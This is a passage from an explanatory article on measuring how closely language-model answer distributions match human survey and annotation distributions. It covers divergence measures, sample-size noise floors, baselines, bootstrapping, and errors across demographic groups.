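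When Q is the sampled distribution, the divergence from the truth to the sample has the same chi-square limit, as *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability* (2025) proves. But the average divergence is infinite at every sample size, because a sample always has some chance of missing an answer. Researchers who count a model's answers therefore can't use the formula as a floor unless they smooth Q.

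### Scores that jump near a tie

Majority accuracy and the Turing-test win rate depend on which answer is more common, and a small change in the sample can reverse the order. If a population splits 51/49, the less popular answer comes out ahead in about 38% of samples of 100 people and ties in another 8%. A sample would need about 6,800 respondents to have a 95% chance of showing the right majority.

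When one person's response reverses the majority, accuracy and the win rate jump, but TV changes by at most 1/n, where n is the number of people sampled. This is one reason win rates tend to have wider error bars than distances.

KL divergence also changes smoothly if none of the model's probabilities is close to zero. But if those probabilities have a floor of 10⁻¹², the divergence rises by about a quarter of a nat when one person in 100 switches to an answer that the model never gives.

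Even a clear majority can disappear in a very small sample. With five respondents to the worked item, A is the sole most common answer 59% of the time and ties for first 18% of the time. If researchers break ties at random, a model that correctly puts A first will be marked right only 68.5% of the time. Sampling error therefore puts a ceiling below 1 on accuracy, just as it gives a distance a noise floor.

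### How many annotators each measure needs

Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, tested how many annotators per item a model needs to learn from. ChaosNLI has 100 labels for each item, so Kohli trained a small language model, DeBERTa, on labels from 3, 5, 10, 20, 50 or all 100 annotators per item. Kohli then tested each trained model on 467 other items, using all 100 labels for each.

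The two measures were KL divergence and entropy correlation, which is the correlation across items between the entropy of the model's answers and the entropy of people's answers. A high entropy correlation means that the model's answers tend to be more spread out on items where people disagree more, even if the amount of spread is wrong. The percentages show how much of the improvement from majority labels to 100 annotators was achieved with each number of annotators.

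| Training labels per item | KL divergence | Share of improvement | Entropy correlation | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label only | 0.232 | 0% | 0.482 | 0% |
| 3 annotators | 0.154 | 81% | 0.569 | 51% |
| 10 annotators | 0.144 | 91% | 0.608 | 74% |
| 20 annotators | 0.140 | 94% | 0.633 | 89% |
| 50 annotators | 0.137 | 98% | 0.648 | 98% |
| 100 annotators | 0.135 | 100% | 0.652 | 100% |

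Kohli concludes that KL divergence needs about 10 annotators and entropy correlation needs 20 to 50. This is because KL divergence depends mainly on the most common answer, whose share a few people can estimate well, whereas entropy also depends on the rarer answers. The same pattern appeared on a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, where three annotators were enough to get 90% of the improvement in KL divergence but only 62% of the improvement in entropy correlation.

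These numbers are for training, and it would be a mistake to use them to justify a *test* set with 10 annotators. With three possible answers, the KL floor is about 0.10 for 10 annotators, while the models trained on 10 and 100 annotators differ by only 0.009. In one check, Kohli trained a model on 80 annotators and tested it against the other 20. Its KL divergence rose from 0.136 in the main test to 0.171. A competing method, which mixes uniform probability into the majority label, went from 0.177 to 0.212. Both scores rose by 0.035, close to the 0.04 rise in the floor that the formula predicts for going from 100 test annotators to 20.

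The exact thresholds may not apply elsewhere, because the model has only 86 million parameters and all of ChaosNLI's language-inference items are contested. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026) warns that this restricted range may distort results from the dataset.

Researchers building a test set on a fixed budget have to choose between more items and more raters per item. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) simulated this choice using distributions fitted to real datasets. One simulated model drew its answers from the same distribution as people, and another from a distribution with 30% noise mixed in. The table shows the smallest budget at which a test could tell the two models apart at the 5% level, with the best number of raters per item in brackets.

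| Dataset | Majority accuracy | TV | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) | 1,000 (200) |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) | 1,000 (300) |
| Offensive language | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) | 1,000 (100) |

Accuracy did best with one or two raters. Pandita and colleagues explain that more answers per item make the most common answer easier to find for both models, which lets the noisy model catch up. In *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026), a summary of this work, Korn and Welty recommend using more items to measure accuracy, and often more than 10 raters per item to capture the full range of opinion. They say about 1,000 annotations can be enough.

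There are good reasons to use more than three to five raters per item, but the larger numbers in the table call for caution. With 1,000 annotations and 300 raters per item, a test has only three items, which can't represent a whole subject. On these datasets, TV had its narrowest confidence intervals with only five to seven raters. The simulated models also gave as many answers per item as there were raters, so adding raters made the estimate of Q more precise. This benefit doesn't apply to a model that states its probabilities directly.

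### How many judgments a preference comparison needs

Preference win rates need enough judgments to distinguish a small advantage from chance. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, uses a standard formula for this. If δ is the distance between the true win rate and 50%, a test at the 5% level has a 90% chance of detecting the difference with

n ≈ 2.63 / δ²

judgments, not counting ties. A win rate of 60% takes about 263 judgments, 56% takes 731 and 55% takes about 1,050.

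Lee applied the formula to 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes each on Arena. The median pair was 32 points from an even split and needed only 26 judgments. But six pairs were within 10 points of an even split, and the median of those six needed 506 judgments. Lee therefore argues that a comparison with no significant winner often had too few judgments, so researchers shouldn't conclude that the models are equally good. This is right, and it also applies to distances from human answers.

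Lee also argues that tests with a fixed set of prompts detect differences more easily than Arena, where users write their own. For the same pairs of models, win rates varied about 1.5 times as much between prompts on Arena as on MT-Bench, a benchmark with fixed prompts. But the margins don't support the argument, because they were typically smaller on MT-Bench, with a median of 28.5 points compared with 32.1 on Arena. The closest tenth of pairs also had smaller margins on MT-Bench.

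Lee suggests running a pilot with 30 to 100 judgments to estimate δ. In one example, a pilot with 50 judgments finds a win rate of 56%, which implies that 731 judgments are needed. But the standard error of such a pilot is about seven points, so the true rate could easily be 50% or 63%. At 63%, about 156 judgments would be enough, and at 50%, no number would be enough. A pilot this small can identify large differences but can't reliably show how many judgments are needed to detect small ones. It is safer to decide in advance what difference would matter and collect enough judgments to detect it.

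### Three baselines

A uniform guess, the zero point of *SimBench*'s scale, is the easiest baseline to calculate because it requires only the number of possible answers. Beating it shows that a model has some information about how people answer, but often not much.

The average answer distribution is a harder baseline to beat. It pools the human answers across all questions or conditions that share the same options, and predicts that pooled distribution for each of them. *Beyond Averages* used this baseline with an unpublished 2010 experiment in which Korean shoppers considered instant noodles under 12 promotions. They said whether they would buy any, which brand and how many packets. The table gives Jensen–Shannon divergence for the first two decisions and Wasserstein distance for the quantity.

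| Prediction | Whether to buy | Brand | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 0.209 | 0.109 | – |
| Average human distribution | 0.001 | 0.074 | 0.641 |
| Best of ten models | 0.003 | 0.014 | 1.467 |

Nearly everyone would buy under every promotion, so the average distribution predicts whether people would buy better than all ten models do, even though the best model does far better than a uniform guess. Only the brand-choice results show that the models could predict how the promotions changed people's answers.

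The average distribution has an unfair advantage if it includes the answers it predicts. Researchers can avoid this by leaving out the question or condition being tested and pooling the rest. Pooling doesn't work if the questions have different options, but a study of particular groups can use the whole population's answers to the same question as a baseline. In Rennard and Xypolopoulos's data, the average TV between a group and the whole population was 0.039 for gender, 0.071 for party and 0.088 for religion. A simulation of religious groups with an average TV of 0.15 would therefore be less accurate than using the national figures for every group.

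The human baseline measures how closely one group of people's answers match another's. Researchers randomly divide the respondents to each question into two halves, calculate the distance between the halves' response distributions, and average the result over many random divisions. KL divergence requires smoothing because some answers given in one half may not appear in the other.

This baseline is higher than the noise floor because the half that acts as the "model" has sampling error of its own. If 100 people answer the worked item, two halves of 50 have an average TV of 0.105. A perfect model that states its probabilities would score 0.074 against one half and 0.052 against all 100 people. A model can therefore beat the human baseline without being better than people at anything.

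A fair comparison gives the human baseline as many answers as the model and scores both against the same people. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) does this by comparing an equally sized human sample with the half used for testing. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) instead scored 53 of its 263 human respondents against the others and got about 0.83 on its overall measure of quality, where higher is better. It calls this the most a perfect model could realistically achieve. But its simulated samples had 100 people, so a perfect model could probably score somewhat higher.

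### Reading a score against a human ceiling

A human baseline can change how good a score looks. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (Kostikova, Pütz and colleagues, 2026) used language models to label statements as showing solidarity with migrants, opposing it, mixing the two or doing neither. With subtypes, there were ten possible labels. Four or five trained students labelled most of the statements used for comparison. The study compared the distribution of three models' votes with the distribution of the students' labels.

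| Compared with the human labels | TV |
|---|---|
| Other human annotators | 0.45 |
| Ensemble of three models | 0.49 |
| Single models | 0.57–0.59 |
| Model labels shuffled between statements | 0.75 |

The ensemble's TV of 0.49 means that nearly half of the probability is in the wrong place, but human annotators were almost as far from each other. If the shuffled labels count as 0 and the human baseline as 100, the ensemble scores 87. The same TV would be a very poor result on a survey question with 1,000 respondents, because two halves of that sample would have almost identical answer distributions.

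The ensemble's position is probably worse than 87 suggests. Splitting four or five annotators leaves only two or three on each side, and groups that small differ a lot by chance. On the worked item, the average TV between two randomly chosen people and three others is 0.46. With three people, matching the ensemble's three votes, the average TV from five others is only 0.38. Comparing the ensemble with three annotators at a time would therefore probably lower the human baseline and widen the gap.

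The single models have the opposite problem, because each gives all its probability to one label. On the worked item, the TV between one random person's label and the distribution of other people's labels averages 0.585, however many others there are, so a single model should be compared with a single annotator. Part of the ensemble's advantage over its members comes from having three votes instead of one.

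Even models that score at the human ceiling on individual statements can produce inaccurate totals. Annotators' random differences largely cancel out over thousands of statements, but a bias that the models share does not. Kostikova and colleagues found that the models chose "none" too often, and that all three were wrong in about two-thirds of the cases where the ensemble was wrong. The ensemble's typical error in estimating how common "none" was in each decade was 12.4 percentage points. Correcting the estimates with a sample of human labels reduced this error to 4.4 points.

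### A bootstrap over respondents and questions

A bootstrap estimates how much a score would change with different people and questions by repeatedly drawing new samples from the existing data. Wein, Homan and colleagues (2023) argue for including both sources of variation when comparing two systems. For models scored against human distributions, the procedure is as follows:

1. Calculate every model's score on the original data, along with the scores of the baselines.
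2. Draw questions at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original test. Some questions will appear several times and others not at all.
3. For each drawn question, draw as many respondents as originally answered it, again with replacement, and keep their survey weights. If the same people answered many questions, draw the people once and use all their answers, because one person's answers are related.
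4. If Q came from repeated answers, redraw the model's answers too.
5. Recalculate P, its mode and every measure. Use the same drawn questions and people for all models, and record the differences between models as well as their scores.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 several thousand times. The middle 95% of the recorded differences gives a confidence interval for the difference between two models.

Many studies resample at only one level. *Beyond Averages* resampled its 12 promotions 10,000 times but did not resample its shoppers, so its intervals leave out part of the uncertainty about what shoppers would choose. Kostikova and colleagues also used 10,000 resamples and scored both models on the same statements each time, which usually narrows the interval for the difference because a hard statement tends to lower both models' scores. Rennard and Xypolopoulos resampled whole surveys, since questions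 in the same survey share respondents.

With few respondents per question, resampling tends to make intervals for a single model's TV too high, because it adds a second round of sampling error to the first. With five respondents per question, a perfect model's TV on items like the worked one averages 0.244 in the original data and roughly 0.31 in the resamples. With enough questions, the whole interval can lie above the original score. A common correction reflects the interval around that score. If the original TV is 0.10 and the middle 95% of resamples runs from 0.09 to 0.16, the corrected interval runs from 0.04 to 0.11. Pandita and colleagues reflect their intervals around the average of the resampled scores, which doesn't remove the bias.

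Reflection corrects for only part of the noise floor, so intervals for the difference between two models are usually more trustworthy than intervals for either model's score. The bootstrap also can't add an answer that no respondent gave. If all five people who answered the worked item chose A or B, C would be missing from every resample, and the tail-dropping model's KL divergence would always be finite.

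## Choosing measures and combining scores across questions and groups

The right measure depends on the claim a researcher wants to make about a model. Averaging scores over questions or groups can hide large errors even when the measure suits the claim.

### The worked item's scores side by side

The table gives the scores of the four invented models and of a model that matches the human distribution exactly. Higher is better for accuracy, agreement and the win rates, and lower is better for KL divergence and TV. Ties in the Turing test count as half a win. The preference win rate compares each model with the exact match and assumes, as before, that judges prefer their own answer.

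| Model | Majority accuracy | Agreement rate | Turing-test win rate | Preference win rate | KL divergence (with 1% smoothing) | TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect match | 1 | 0.415 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 (0) | 0 |
| Mode-only | 1 | 0.55 | 0.725 | 0.568 | infinite (1.61) | 0.45 |
| Tail-dropping | 1 | 0.45 | 0.555 | 0.518 | infinite (0.45) | 0.15 |
| Order-swapping | 0 | 0.378 | 0.436 | 0.481 | 0.054 (0.05) | 0.15 |
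| Uniform | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.367 | 0.459 | 0.124 (0.12) | 0.217 |

The mode-only model is first or tied for first on accuracy, agreement and both win rates, but last or tied for last on KL divergence and TV. The agreement rate and both win rates reward the most common answer, so on this item they rank the models by how often each model answers A.

KL divergence and TV compare each of the model's shares with the human share, so answering A too often makes the score worse. They disagree about the tail-dropping model because they penalise gaps differently. The tail-dropping model's share for C and the order-swapping model's share for A are both 15 points too low, and TV treats these gaps as equal. KL divergence depends on ratios, so it penalises the gap for C more, because the tail-dropping model gives C nothing while the order-swapping model still gives A 73% of its human share.

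One simple check of a measure is whether it ranks a model that matches the human distribution exactly above every other model. Of the four measures, only KL divergence and TV do this, and TV can fail when only a few people answered each question.

### Which faults each measure detects

Real models usually have several faults at once, but the next table shows each one separately. It also includes Wasserstein-1 distance, which measures how far probability has to move along an ordered scale to turn one distribution into the other.

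| Fault | Majority accuracy | Turing-test win rate | KL divergence | TV | Wasserstein-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong most common answer | detected | usually detected | depends on size of gap | depends on size of gap | depends on size of gap |
| Too little spread | missed | often rewarded | detected | detected | detected |
| Missing rare answer | missed | usually rewarded | heavy penalty | penalty equal to its share | penalty depends on share and distance |
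| Answers far from the human ones on a scale | missed | missed | missed | missed | detected |
| Groups wrong, total right | missed | missed | missed | missed | missed |
| Unrealistic combinations of answers | missed | missed | missed | missed | missed |

Researchers can detect wrong group distributions by scoring each group separately. The preference win rate is not in the table because it doesn't use the human shares.

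Different faults in a model can produce a high KL divergence or TV. Comparing the entropies of P and Q shows whether the model's answers are too concentrated, and the share of people whose answer the model never gives shows how much of the population it leaves out.

### Ordered scales

Suppose everyone answers 1 on a scale from 1 to 5. A model that always answers 2 is closer than one that always answers 5, but both have a TV of 1 and an infinite KL divergence. Their Wasserstein-1 distances are 1 and 4.

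For a scale with points one step apart, the distance is

W₁(P, Q) = Σ |F_P(k) − F_Q(k)|

F_P(k) is the share of people who answer k or lower, and F_Q(k) is the model's probability of answering k or lower. The sum runs over every point except the last. Each term is the amount of probability that has to cross the boundary between k and the next point.

Suppose A, B and C on the worked item meant "low", "medium" and "high". The tail-dropping model gives "low" 60% of the time, compared with 55% of people, and gives "medium" or lower 100% of the time, compared with 85%. Its distance is the sum of these two gaps, 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20. The distance is 0.15 for the order-swapping model, 0.40 for the uniform model and 0.60 for the mode-only model.

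Wasserstein-1 therefore favours the order-swapping model, although the two models tie on TV. If C were the middle answer, the order-swapping model would score 0.30 and the tail-dropping model 0.15, so Wasserstein-1 only makes sense if the answers have a real order. TV is a better choice for unordered answers such as brands or political parties.

Any probability that has to move goes at least one step and at most K − 1 steps on a scale with K points, so

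TV(P, Q) ≤ W₁(P, Q) ≤ (K − 1) TV(P, Q)

Dividing W₁ by its maximum, K − 1, gives a score between 0 and 1 that accounts for the length of the scale. A distance of 1 is a fifth of the maximum on a six-point scale but a tenth on an eleven-point scale. The formula treats all steps between adjacent options as equal, although moving from "neutral" to "agree" may mean more to respondents than moving from "agree" to "strongly agree".

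Merging answers can change which model looks better. On the five-point vaccine question, Huang and Lee found a distance of 0.67 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.56 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the answers are merged into three categories (disagree, neutral and agree), the distances are 0.34 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.39 for Claude, so GPT-5.4-mini looks better. Merging the two "agree" answers hides GPT-5.4-mini's error of predicting that 68% of people would strongly agree. TV on the three categories is 0.30 for both models, although one erred towards agreement and the other towards disagreement.

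Wasserstein-1 also penalizes a model only slightly for leaving out a middle answer. If a model matched people on the vaccine question except that it moved the 26% who were neutral to "agree", its distance would be only 0.26 out of a possible 4. A researcher interested in undecided people should report the share of neutral answers separately.

### Matching the measure to the claim

Each of the claims below needs its own measure and something to compare the score with.

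| Claim about the model | Main measure | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| It gives one widely accepted answer | Agreement rate, or preference win rate for free text | Always giving the most common answer, or a strong rival system |
| It predicts individuals | Individual-level accuracy, or average error on a scale | A regression on the same personal details |
| It reproduces population shares | TV, or Wasserstein-1 for ordered answers | The average human distribution |
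| It keeps minority answers | KL divergence and the share of people it leaves out | A uniform guess with the same smoothing |

*VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025), a health benchmark, uses a different measure for each of three goals. For 1,649 situations, a model should present the range of reasonable views, and its score is the percentage of listed values that its reply covers. When the situation is someone abstaining from vaccination, those values are health, autonomy and a duty to protect others. For another 15,340 items, the model should follow a stated viewpoint, and the score is accuracy. For the remaining 1,857, it should match the shares of people who give each answer, and the score is the Jensen–Shannon distance.

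Shetty and colleagues tested eight language models with and without alignment training, and which version did better depended on the goal. With ordinary prompts, all eight covered more values after alignment training, with coverage for Gemma 7B rising from 23% to 39%. But the versions without this training generally came closer to the distribution of human answers.

The benchmark also tested ModPlural, a method that combines a main model with other models that represent different communities. For all eight aligned models, ModPlural covered fewer values than a simple instruction to include diverse views, but it was sometimes the best method on answer shares. A single score for all three goals would have hidden these differences.

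Coverage also doesn't account for how common each view is. A reply gets as much credit for mentioning a view that 1% of people hold as for mentioning the majority view, so high coverage isn't evidence that a model can accurately estimate what share of people hold each view.

Claims about individuals are especially hard to support. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes 19 studies of digital twins, language models that simulate particular people. The researchers gave each twin a real person's answers to more than 500 questions and compared the twin with that person on 164 new outcomes. The average correlation between twins and people was 0.20, which corresponds to about 4% of the variation in people's answers. The twins were only modestly more accurate than the same model without personal information.

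Even two measures of individual prediction can rank models differently. Huang and Lee used mean absolute error and weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and penalises larger misses more. On the vaccine question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best kappa of three models (0.32) but the largest mean absolute error, 0.97 points compared with 0.70 for a regression.

Kappa can rise when predictions become more spread out, even if they don't get more accurate. Huang and Lee compared several prompts, and kappa rose in 23 of 24 comparisons, but mean squared error also rose in eight of those 23. On a question about federal oversight of vaccine safety, more formal prompts raised Claude's kappa by 0.046 but moved its answer distribution further from the human one, so choosing the prompt by kappa would have made the simulated population less realistic.

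### Individuals and distributions in one competition

Leonardelli and colleagues' 2025 competition scored predictions of response distributions and of individual annotators' responses on the same four datasets. Two of the datasets use rating scales. One has about 7,000 replies rated for sarcasm from 1 to 6, and the other has 500 pairs of questions rated for similarity in meaning from −5 to 5. For these two datasets, the organisers scored predicted distributions with Wasserstein distance and individual predictions with the average error as a share of the scale's range.

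The other two datasets have unordered labels. In one, annotators marked 18,778 online exchanges in nine languages as ironic or not, and in the other they labelled 500 natural language inference items, sometimes giving an item more than one label. The organisers used Manhattan distance, which is twice TV, to score predicted distributions and the error rate to score predictions of individual annotators' labels. They adapted these measures for the items that allow several labels.

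Systems ranked similarly on the two tasks. Opt-ICL, DeMeVa, twinhter and McMaster were the top four on both, in that order. But the top three teams calculated their distributions from their predictions for individual annotators, so the two rankings aren't independent.

Results on the two tasks differed more on the irony dataset. Lower scores are better in both columns, and the baseline always gives the most frequent distribution or label from the training data.

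| System | Distributions (Manhattan distance) | Individuals (error rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL | 0.422 | 0.289 |
| twinhter | 0.447 | 0.319 |
| BoN Appetite | 0.466 | 0.414 |
| Most frequent baseline | 0.518 | 0.316 |

BoN Appetite beat the baseline on distributions but made many more errors about individuals. Opt-ICL was the only team in the competition to beat the baseline on individual irony judgements by a statistically significant margin.

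The distribution scores also include a lot of sampling error, because each exchange had only about five annotators. If 30% of people would call each exchange ironic, even a perfect prediction would have an expected Manhattan distance of about 0.35. All the annotators in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the results don't measure how well the systems would predict new people.

### Averaging over questions

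One near-zero probability can dominate a model's average KL divergence. Suppose a model has a KL divergence of 0.05 on each of 99 questions. On the hundredth, people split 80/20, and the model gives the less common answer a probability of 10⁻⁹. Its KL divergence on that question is 3.64, which raises its average to 0.086. A second model with a KL divergence of 0.08 on every question would have a better average despite doing worse on 99 of the 100.

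The first model's TV on the hundredth question is 0.20, which adds only 0.002 to its average over 100 questions. Reporting the median KL divergence as well as the mean would help, since the first model's median is 0.05 and the second's is 0.08. Listing the questions with the highest scores would also help.

An average score also depends on which questions are included. Verasight, a survey company with a commercial interest in the subject, tested several ways to replace respondents with AI. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, reports that one system came within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll on Donald Trump's approval rating but was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. A test made up of familiar questions would therefore be a poor guide to how the system would do on new ones.

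Increasing the number of simulated respondents from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 points to 6.7, so nearly all of the error came from the model rather than the sample size.

Leonardelli and colleagues combined their four datasets by averaging each team's ranks. This avoids adding up distances with different maximums, but it ignores how far apart the teams were and gives a dataset of 500 question pairs as much weight as one of 18,778 exchanges. Teams that skipped a dataset received the random baseline's score on it. PromotionGo tied for first on irony distributions, its only entry, but came seventh overall, mostly because it skipped the other three datasets.

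Combining different measures into one score also makes the result depend on how they are weighted. On the worked item, the average of majority accuracy, 1 − TV and the Turing-test win rate is 0.83 for the perfect match, 0.80 for the tail-dropping model and 0.76 for the mode-only model. If the win rate counts twice, the perfect match and the mode-only model both score 0.75, even though the mode-only model gives no probability to the answers of 45% of people. It is therefore better to report the measures separately.

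### Errors that cancel between groups

Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical example in which group errors cancel completely. Two groups of equal size answer a question with two options. 80% of one group and 20% of the other choose A, and a model reverses these shares. The overall split is 50/50 for both people and the model, so TV and KL divergence are both 0 overall. Within each group, TV is 0.6 and KL divergence is 0.83.

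Errors can cancel like this because the overall gap for an answer is a weighted average of the groups' gaps. With w_g as group g's share of the population,

|Σ w_g [P_g(x) − Q_g(x)]| ≤ Σ w_g |P_g(x) − Q_g(x)|

Summing over all answers and halving both sides shows that the overall TV is never larger than the average of the groups' TVs. The two are equal only if, for every answer, no two groups' errors have opposite signs. The inequality applies to groups that don't overlap. Wu and Bodhwani warn against combining overlapping groups in this way because a Black Republican, for example, would count twice, once as Black and once as Republican.

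A model can also match the overall distribution perfectly while missing or reversing the differences between groups. Suppose again that people under 40 split 40%, 45% and 15% on the worked item and that older people, the other half of the population, split 70%, 15% and 15%. A model that gives both groups the overall shares of 55%, 30% and 15% has a TV of 0.15 in each group. A model that swaps the two groups' shares has a TV of 0.30 in each. Both have an overall TV of 0. Older people choose A 30 percentage points more often than younger people, but the first model predicts no difference and the second predicts that older people choose it 30 points less often. Comparing the predicted and real differences between groups would reveal both errors.

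Studies have found that models flatten differences between demographic groups in some cases and exaggerate them in others. *Necessary for What?* (2026), which examines the answer distributions that models give for such groups, reports flattening. It leaves out many comparisons between small groups because the survey data can't support them, and suggests that the flattening could be worse for those groups.

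In the Pew Research Center report *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and five colleagues (2026) tested whether surveys of digital twins could reproduce the results of high-quality opinion polls. They concluded that the synthetic surveys estimate public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Synthetic respondents also tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal (see the chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*).

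Both of these faults would appear if each twin gave the most likely answer for a person with its profile. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another favour a policy. All the twins in the first group would then favour it, and none in the second would. If the groups were the same size, the overall share would still be correct at 50%, but the TV in each group would be 0.40.

Verasight's first synthetic samples also had much larger errors in subgroups than overall. According to its *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, they came within four percentage points of real results on common political questions, but the error averaged 10 points in subgroups and reached 30 in the smallest ones. Some of the error in the smallest subgroups is probably noise in the human data.

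In Huang and Lee's vaccine data, Claude Sonnet 4.6's predictions were off by an average of 1.62 points for Republicans and 0.60 for Democrats. Gemini 3 Flash's average prediction for the whole sample was 0.05 points too high, but its predictions for individual Republicans were off by an average of 1.23 points. Hou and Wang conclude in their review that models can approximate some population distributions, but that small groups and small differences between groups need separate evaluation.

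But group errors don't always cancel. Bang and colleagues found that two models' errors for party groups correlated with their errors for everyone, at 0.68 and 0.77. If such a model overestimates support for a policy overall, it will usually overestimate it among Republicans too. Researchers who already have a real national result can therefore estimate a group's result by adding the model's predicted difference between the group and the nation.

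Bang and colleagues tried this on 20 groups in the General Social Survey. When the two models estimated a group's answers directly, they were as accurate as polls of 6 and 8 group members. Adding their predicted differences to the real national result made them as accurate as polls of 34 and 28. But using the national result alone for every group was as accurate as a poll of 36, so the predicted differences didn't help.

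Simulated people can match the real distribution of answers to every question within every group and still combine answers unrealistically. Suppose half the population answers "yes" to two questions and the other half answers "no" to both. If simulated people answer each question at random, the shares for both questions will be right, but half of the simulated people will have a combination of answers that no real person has.

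In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026), Kumagae and Kaneko measured how far each real respondent's set of answers was from the nearest simulated one, relative to the distances between real people. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports that all six language models they tested left some real respondents without a close match. Under the main settings, the models also did worse than a baseline that drew each answer independently from the human shares. The baseline had the advantage of using the real shares, but this is still a poor result for the models because the baseline ignored every connection between a person's answers.

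### A reporting checklist

A paper that compares a model with human answers should report:

1. Who answered, when, how many people answered each question, and the exact wording. It should also explain how weights, refusals and "don't know" answers affected P.
2. The model's version and how the researchers obtained Q, including the prompt, temperature, order of the options and number of draws.
3. The claim being tested, and whether the researchers chose the measure before they saw the results.
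4. For accuracy, whose answer counts as correct and what happens when two answers tie.
5. For KL divergence, the direction, the base of the logarithm, the smoothing rule and the results with a different amount of smoothing.
6. For Wasserstein-1, the number that each answer stands for and whether the score is a share of the maximum distance.
7. For a win rate, which kind it is, the opponent, the judges if there are any, and how ties count.
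8. The entropies of P and Q, and the share of people whose answer the model never gives.
9. The noise floor and the scores of simple baselines, including a regression if the claim is about individuals.
10. The score and number of respondents for each group, and both the predicted and the real differences between groups.
11. The weight of each question, dataset and group in any average, the treatment of missing results, the median as well as the mean, and confidence intervals that allow for the choice of both people and questions.
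12. P and Q for every question, so that readers can calculate any measure that the paper leaves out.
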